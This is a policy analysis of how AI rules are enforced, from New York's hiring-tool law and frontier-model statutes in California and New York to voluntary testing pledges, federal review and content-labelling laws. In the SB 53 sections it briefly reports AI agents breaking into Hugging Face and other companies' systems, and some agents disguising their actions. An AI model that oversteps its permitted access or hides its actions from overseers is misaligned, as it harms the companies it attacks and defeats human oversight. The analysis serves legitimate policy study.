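In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same companies' audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of which never reached the department.

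If all 17 problems were real breaches, the department noticed about 6% of them. At that rate, a fine would have to be about 17 times what an employer gains from a breach to deter the employer.

Judging an adversarial test is much harder than the task the department's reviewers had, which was to check a short public document against a list of required contents. They had an official workbook for this and could consult a city technology office, but the Comptroller found that they had used neither. The department failed at ordinary administration, before it reached any difficult question about measuring bias. A disclosure law still needs officials to read the documents properly, which legislators often overlook when they assume it will be cheap to run.

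The law is partly to blame because, as Wright and colleagues point out, enforcement relies on complaints and the department has no power to investigate on its own initiative. Rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they were never told about. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate.

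The city could solve more of the problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to file each year either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Anyone could then see that an employer who filed neither had broken the law. Officials would still have to investigate to prove that a statement was false, but they would start with a list of employers and the name of the person who signed each statement.

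### What California and New York require of AI developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both apply to developers of the most capable AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has also enacted a law on these models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

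California and New York use numerical thresholds to define which companies have duties. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and had revenue, including its affiliates', above $500 million in the previous year. A company can't escape these definitions by redescribing how its managers make decisions. Nobody seriously doubts that OpenAI and Google are covered, so if either published no safety framework, anyone could recognise the breach.

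The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model poses such a risk, what it does about the risk and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

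Neither law requires red-teaming. A developer has to describe how it assesses risk, but its method doesn't have to involve attacks. Similarly, Fryc finds in *Incentives or Obligations?* that developers must disclose how they use outside technical standards but don't have to follow them.

Both laws do, however, penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that promises 200 hours of expert attacks on every model takes on a legal duty, which a state could enforce by checking the logs. Because a promise of "appropriate testing" commits the company to almost nothing, the laws give a cautious lawyer a reason to make the framework vaguer. A company can also drop an inconvenient promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

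An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that legislators dropped this requirement to address opposition, and also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
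| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Red-teaming | Only if the company's framework promises it | Only if the company's framework promises it |

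The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* adds a registration system. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies its owners and contacts. A new office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, charge them for the cost of running the system, and fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to file. The office can also write rules and add reporting requirements. It could probably make developers report how long they tested a model and who did the testing, but it is much less clear whether it could order the tests.

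These penalties are small. The RAISE Act originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A company that saved $300 million by skipping tests it had promised would profit even if it were certain to pay a $1 million penalty, unless a court counted 300 separate violations. The threat of an embarrassing investigation probably deters large developers more than the fine does.

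Smaller developers face even less risk of penalties. Both laws prohibit all frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could train one of the world's most capable models, lie about its dangers and owe no penalty under those clauses, though it might still be liable under general laws against deception.

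Neither law helps much with attribution. They don't require developers to mark content, which a separate California law covers, or to log what agents do. A developer that reports an incident identifies itself as the source, but only after it has worked out that its own model was responsible.

### The first complaints

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

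OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project objected that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

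To decide this case, a court would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and then settle a technical question that OpenAI says it can't answer definitively. Good faith might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. Courts often interpret ambiguous insurance policies against the insurer that wrote them. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, and adding one would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

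In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. This accusation should be easier to judge, because a court can compare the documents OpenAI promised with those on its website. There could still be a dispute over what counts as a published assessment, since SB 53 lets a developer include the required summaries in a longer document such as a system card.

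Both complaints came from outsiders who compared what OpenAI had published with what it did. Public disclosure can work well for detecting breaches when experts are watching only a few companies. New York's job applicants had a much harder time noticing breaches because they often couldn't know that a tool existed. However, the Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had announced no lawsuit or penalty under the law.

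### The incident that the law missed

California's SB 53 already required developers to report critical safety incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake.

The definition of an incident explains the gap. It covers cases where stolen model weights or a loss of control leads to death or injury, or where harm occurs on the catastrophic scale. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". METR found that some agents had disguised their actions, but only on a small scale, so a prosecutor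 would have had a weak argument. New York copied this definition, so unless the new office adds to it, a company could have a similar escape in 2027 without having to report it to the state.

California has investigated anyway. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation announced in August and a subpoena served on OpenAI at the end of September. SB 53 could still matter here, even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. If OpenAI promised containment measures in its framework and didn't carry them out, the state could sue.

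Other states used older laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of earlier break-ins and of staff complaints about testing safeguards, and to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

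That last request conflicts with the purpose of a testing mandate. To learn whether a model can carry out difficult attacks, a developer has to let it attempt them, and the EU's rules call for such tests. If one authority requires the tests and another demands that they stop, the company can't comply with both. A legislature could avoid the conflict by setting containment standards in the same law that requires the tests.

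Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Federal pre-emption

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP's report, the order relies on lawsuits by the US Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It could argue that the law burdens trade between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The funding threat may work better, because a state could lose money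 before a court rules on its law. The threat didn't stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act later that month.

Congress, unlike the president, can override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, the bill would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. It would replace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws with similar federal duties, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

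The best argument for a single federal law is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, and fifty slightly different frameworks would add paperwork without making the model safer. That argument is weaker while New York's law closely follows California's. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the current minimum into a maximum, and that states had acted to protect people while Congress stalled.

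The draft federal bill would make it easier to enforce the disclosure duties that states already have, because developers would be liable for up to $1 million a day. A year-long breach could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated it as one violation. But the draft would probably block a state law requiring red-teaming before release, because such a law would regulate development. Local Law 144 would probably survive because it governs employers' use of hiring tools. Whether the larger penalties are worth giving up state testing requirements depends on how soon Congress would require testing itself.

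### Compelled speech and trade secrets

Disclosure laws can also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's election deepfake laws because they could discourage parody and satire. Those laws restricted what people could publish, while a law like SB 53 requires a company to describe its own product. Courts are usually more lenient about such requirements if the information is factual and uncontroversial.

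Courts are less lenient about laws that require companies to give opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on a contested subject, even if only to officials in confidence. An AI developer could argue that a forecast of catastrophic risk is also an opinion. The state could reply that the forecast, like a crash-test report, concerns the safety of the company's own product rather than the value of anyone's speech.

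A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring companies to disclose facts, such as how long testers spent on a model, instead of forecasts. Requiring companies to run the tests may be safer still, because that regulates conduct rather than speech. States chose disclosure because it burdens companies less, but disclosure laws may be easier to challenge.

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged another California law in court, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compels speech and destroys the value of trade secrets without compensation. California argues that customers can learn something useful from a high-level summary without competitors learning how to build the same model. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its claimed secrets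 too generally.

The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in 1984, when Monsanto objected to the government's disclosure of its pesticide data. The Court held that a company had no claim if it had submitted the data knowing that the government might disclose it, but could have one if the government had promised secrecy. Developers that release new models in California now know about AB 2013. They have a better argument about older models, because the law also covers systems released as early as January 2022, before it was passed.

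SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid much of this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. An attorney general can subpoena that text, so a state may still be able to prove a breach. But the breach may go unnoticed, because the Midas Project and other outsiders see only the published version.

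## Have voluntary testing commitments been kept?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary testing promises and weakened others, and in many cases outsiders can't tell what the companies have done. No American law requires developers to attack their own models before releasing them, but the leading American developers do, and several let government testers try too. They first promised to do this testing to the White House in 2023 and have repeated the promise several times since. A company that breaks such a promise may be embarrassed, but no authority can fine it for the breach itself.

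### The case for relying on promises

Voluntary commitments are faster to adopt than laws. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models. The EU's legal duty to do so took effect two years later, and the Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring it until August 2026. A legislature writing detailed testing rules in 2023 would also have designed them for chatbots, because agents that break into other companies' systems were not yet a practical worry.

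Voluntary commitments have also given governments access they had no legal power to demand. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023 with the developers' consent. In 2025 its American counterpart CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two new security flaws. An attack exploiting them worked about half the time and let the attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A formal inspection might well have been slower, because the company would have had a reason to dispute the finding.

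Through such work, officials learn what a good test looks like, which Liu counts among soft law's main benefits. A regulator that has to prove what the "state of the art" was will need that knowledge.

Most soft law provides no way to make anyone comply. In a 2021 survey of 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University found that only about 31% publicly mentioned any enforcement mechanism, whether internal or external. But companies may keep a promise that nobody enforces, so studies of what they did are better evidence of whether they kept their commitments.

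### The White House pledges of 2023

By July 2024, 16 companies had signed eight commitments to the White House, including promises to conduct internal and external red-teaming, protect model weights against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated images and audio. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

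The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the risks listed in the pledge, and they were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

The weakest item was the security of model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. The average score is given as 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The lower figure must be closer, because the other five companies scored at most 67%, so the average could not exceed 21%. The second-weakest item was rewards for reporting flaws, at 34%.

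Content marking scored highest, at 92%. Half of the companies made no image or audio models, so most of them met this commitment without doing anything, but the eight that made such models still averaged about 84%. Many had adopted the existing C2PA standard. It probably also helped that outsiders can check published images for marks but can't see how a company guards its weights.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. A company with excellent security might have good reason not to publicize it. The scores are generous in other ways, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct pointed the opposite way, and they couldn't tell whether the pledge had changed what a company did. The 53% therefore measures how much outsiders can confirm, and the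 true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

The pledge was also vague about which models it covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a developer could have released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still kept the promise. The September version, which covered eight more companies, applied to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

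### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more precise promise, and four more joined later. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would red-team their models for severe threats, both internally and with outsiders, and each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

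Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which suggests that the deadline had some effect. The promise required little of the most prominent signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because they already had frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that the Seoul text drew on those frameworks.

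Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

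METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks. Nine define capability thresholds, such as a model being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and state conditions for halting development or deployment. Fewer than half of the 20 signatories had therefore put these two central parts of the promise in writing, at least in this form.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same 12 documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria require much more than the Seoul text does, so these scores don't mean that the companies broke their commitments. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have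 scored only 54%.

The frameworks' vague wording is a more serious problem for enforcement, because nobody can show that a company violated a framework that allows almost any decision. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and it isn't clear who has the final say. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

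In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made the model available in March and published a report on its safety tests some weeks later. It told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after release, and maintained that it was honouring its public commitments. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised outside red-teaming, but the commitments don't clearly require it before release or by a government body. Nobody was appointed to settle disputes, so the accusation led to no ruling.

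Companies have also changed their promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a dangerous threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a company can argue that it hasn't broken its word. But a promise not to release a dangerous model is much weaker if it lapses as soon as a rival releases one.

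*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes, as a partial remedy, that an outsider check whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commission such reviews. A reviewer can establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, but has little basis for judging whether it kept a commitment to act "as appropriate".

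### The federal review of 2026

Executive Order 14409 offers developers a government test of their models before release. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing the signing of a similar order. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access to new models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order asks for up to 30 days.

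*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access to it before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government can also help choose those partners, which might include power grid operators or banks.

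Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the time that the EU's Code of Practice gives as enough for most evaluations. But the order asks for at most 30 days, so a company that offered two would still be taking part. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so the review could miss that a model had become better at helping with biological weapons.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that officials were about to show companies a draft. By 9 September the government still hadn't published the framework, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president to ask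 for its release. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they accept that some parts may need to stay secret, but object that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a developer gave the testers what the framework asks for.

### Is the federal review really voluntary?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the US government issued a mandatory export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the ban applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for all its customers.

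Two weeks later, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a letter to Anthropic from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and "future models". OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked the government picking the customers.

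The directive can't have been a punishment for refusing the new review, because the framework for that review didn't exist yet. The order's ban on mandatory licensing doesn't prevent another such directive, because the ban limits only what the order itself authorises, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from a separate statute. A developer that declines a review now knows that the government can use other powers to stop it from selling a model. The review is legally voluntary, but the largest developers have a strong practical reason to cooperate. It will be unclear how strong that reason is unless a developer refuses the review and releases a capable model anyway.

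Losing all sales of a flagship model for almost three weeks probably hurts a company far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. But export control is a poor way to enforce a testing duty. Officials don't have to identify a test that the company skipped or did badly, so the company can't know in advance how much testing is enough. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual review by courts. The European Commission has to give reasons for its decisions, which slows it down but lets developers know what they did wrong.

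### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, Trump signed a further agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign this one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

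The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. The last column below describes how an outsider could check each promise.

| Date | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company announces |
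| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord | Only what the company announces |

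The dates are an improvement, since the Seoul deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish. But a company that misses them faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December and keep the promise even if the auditor never reported.

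In its statement, quoted in a second Reuters report, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House calls for controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This responds directly to the summer's intrusions and suggests what the auditors might examine. An auditor could test part of it by checking whether an evaluation environment really has no internet connection. However, the published promises don't mention adversarial testing or how much access the auditors will get.

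### Britain, Japan and Singapore

Britain's experience shows that promised access can arrive slowly. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. *Politico* reported the following April that most of them had not yet let the British institute do so. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes on the same day in 2026, while the White House was still drafting its order.

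Voluntary access has produced some of the best public evidence about how well safeguards work, including the institute's timed searches for universal jailbreaks. But the institute can't require a company to provide a version of its model without safeguards, or punish one that releases a model before sharing it, as Google did. It also can't order a developer to fix the problems it finds. A developer with something to hide could decline testing, so the institute's results come from companies that were willing to be tested.

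Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Under the Act, businesses are asked to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights and then issue guidance, but the Act contains no fines. Japan's AI safety institute published a voluntary guide to red-teaming in 2024. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but regulators in several other countries were also pressing it, so it is hard to know how much Japan's request contributed.

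Singapore has concentrated on making tests easier to run. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, and in 2024 it added Project Moonshot, a free tool that includes red-teaming of language models. A 2025 pilot paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that ready-made test data seldom suited the product, and that they often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. A regulator could use those findings to write better rules. But the pilot covered products such as business chatbots, not the training of the most capable models, and a company that expected an embarrassing result had no reason to volunteer.

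### How a promise becomes binding

Some soft law eventually gains legal force, and Liu compares a case where this happened with one where it didn't. In the first, the government could turn NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework into a standard for federal agencies without creating many new institutions, because every agency already had a chief information officer responsible for security and an inspector general who audited it each year. The government also made agency heads answerable for the results. Contractors and other companies then adopted the framework because the government had built its audits and budgets around it.

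The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights began similarly in 2012, as a voluntary code giving people seven rights over their data. The administration said from the start that it wanted Congress to make the code law. Industry criticized its 2015 draft bill as a barrier to innovation, campaigners criticized it as full of loopholes, and no member of Congress introduced it. Liu attributes the difference to control, because the government could give orders to its own agencies but was not Facebook's customer and did not pay for Google's computing.

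Two cases can't prove a general rule, and privacy was also a more divisive subject than cybersecurity. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it gives some hope for AI testing because the federal government buys a lot of AI and could refuse to buy any model whose developer hadn't met a testing standard. But the government can use the same leverage for whatever it wants, including against safety. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. The leverage is also limited because a developer with enough private customers can do without government contracts.

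Once a standard is in a contract, breaking it has ordinary legal consequences. A bank that buys a model can require 200 hours of adversarial testing and claim damages if the developer skipped them. A company that lies to the federal government about meeting a contract's terms may also have to pay three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle claims that it had not met NIST security requirements in defence and space contracts. A former chief information officer of one of its laboratories brought the case and received a share of the money. An AI company's own testers would be equally able to notice a false claim about testing.

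Safe harbours reward companies that follow standards or test their systems. Fryc explains that Texas gives a company a defence against the state's AI law if it follows NIST's AI risk framework or a similar standard. The company has to prove that it complied, so it has a reason to keep good records, which a regulator would otherwise have to extract from it. The law also offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing. This removes a disincentive to test, since a company's search for faults may otherwise produce evidence for people suing it. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further by protecting developers from some product-liability claims if they test their systems and send the attorney general their red-teaming results.

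A safe harbour tied to an undemanding standard could protect careless companies. NIST's AI framework sets no minimum number of attacks or pass mark, so a developer could follow it and still test badly. Courts are somewhat stricter when no statute gives protection. According to Fryc, they often accept industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, but they have allowed punitive damages against companies that met the standard but knew a danger remained.

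Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers, including by falsely claiming to follow a voluntary code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million in a case about tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. One charge was that it had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. The Commission could seek a fine because Google was subject to an earlier order. For a first offence, it can usually obtain only an order, and can seek a fine if the company later breaks that order.

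This works best for statements about the past or present. If one of the six companies says it has hired an auditor when it hasn't, the Commission has a simple case, provided the claim matters to customers. If the company said it would "aim to" convene a board committee and never did, the Commission would have to show that the company never meant to try.

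## What has happened where AI labels are compulsory?

AI companies kept their promise to mark AI-generated content better than any other promise they made to the White House. China, South Korea, India, the EU and California have since made marking compulsory. So far, the large image generators usually mark their files, but social media platforms often don't display the marks. China appears to be the only one of the five to have announced penalties.

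| Law | In force | Who has duties | Kind of mark | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | Generators, platforms, app stores and users | Visible and hidden | Internet regulator and other agencies | None of their own; other laws apply |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Companies offering generative AI | Visible, or hidden with a notice; clear notice for deepfakes | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
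| India's amended IT Rules | February 2026 | Generation tools and large social platforms | Visible, plus hidden where feasible | IT ministry and courts | Loss of immunity for users' posts |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026, or December 2026 for marking by older systems | Generators, and organisations publishing deepfakes | Hidden from generators, visible from publishers | AI Office and national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
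| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2026, or January 2027 for platforms and model hosts | Generators with over 1 million monthly users | Hidden, plus visible if the user wants it | Attorney General, city and county lawyers | $5,000 per violation per day |

The EU postponed part of its labelling duty shortly before it took effect. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that generators on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, while newer ones had to add them at once. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) noted on 2 December that this grace period had ended. During those four months, an authority that found an unmarked image had to establish when its generator first went on the market before it could call the missing mark a breach.

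The penalties differ widely. Korea's maximum fine can deter only breaches worth less than about $20,000 to the company. A company whose AI generator violated California's law for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day. India has no fixed fine for a missing label, but a platform that loses its immunity can be sued over what its users post, which could cost far more. Korea's Act also separately requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce those models' risks.

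In the EU, the AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. According to the European Commission, the AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems, such as a small company's image app that runs on someone else's model. The Commission adds that enforcement will depend on member states giving those authorities enough resources.

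### Why the laws rely on platforms

A hidden mark helps a person scrolling through a feed only if software reads it and shows a label. A handful of social media platforms can do that for content from thousands of generators. They also have user accounts, moderators and a business in the country, so a regulator can find and pressure them.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires AI services to label the content they generate. If someone uses Jimeng AI, a generator owned by ByteDance, to make a video of a flooded street, Jimeng must put a visible notice on the video and write its own name or code, along with a content number, into the file's metadata. If the user asks for a copy without the visible notice, Jimeng may provide it once the user agrees to take responsibility for labelling it, but it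 must then keep a log of the request for at least six months.

The user posts the video on Weibo, a social media platform, which must check the metadata. If Weibo finds the hidden mark, it labels the video as AI-generated. If the mark is missing but the user declares that AI made the video, Weibo labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but Weibo detects other traces of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI-generated content. Weibo also adds its own name and a content number to the metadata. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content and check its labelling documents.

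The "suspected" label matters most for enforcement, because the platform has a duty to label even when the generator has not added the required mark. But the platform has to guess from the picture or sound, and such guesses are often wrong. Paul Friedl, in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), accepts that this kind of detection is less reliable than a mark, but points out that it can be the only option against people who strip marks or use generators that never add them. Labelling a picture "suspected" is a reasonable compromise, since it does less damage to an honest photographer than stating that the picture is fake.

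India also requires its largest platforms to ask users whether AI made an upload, check the answer by technical means and label the upload if it did. From January 2027, California will require platforms to read and display AI marks and forbid them to knowingly strip the marks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places no such duties on platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the steps the largest platforms can take against systemic risks, but Friedl doubts that the Act will produce the cooperation Article 50 depends on.

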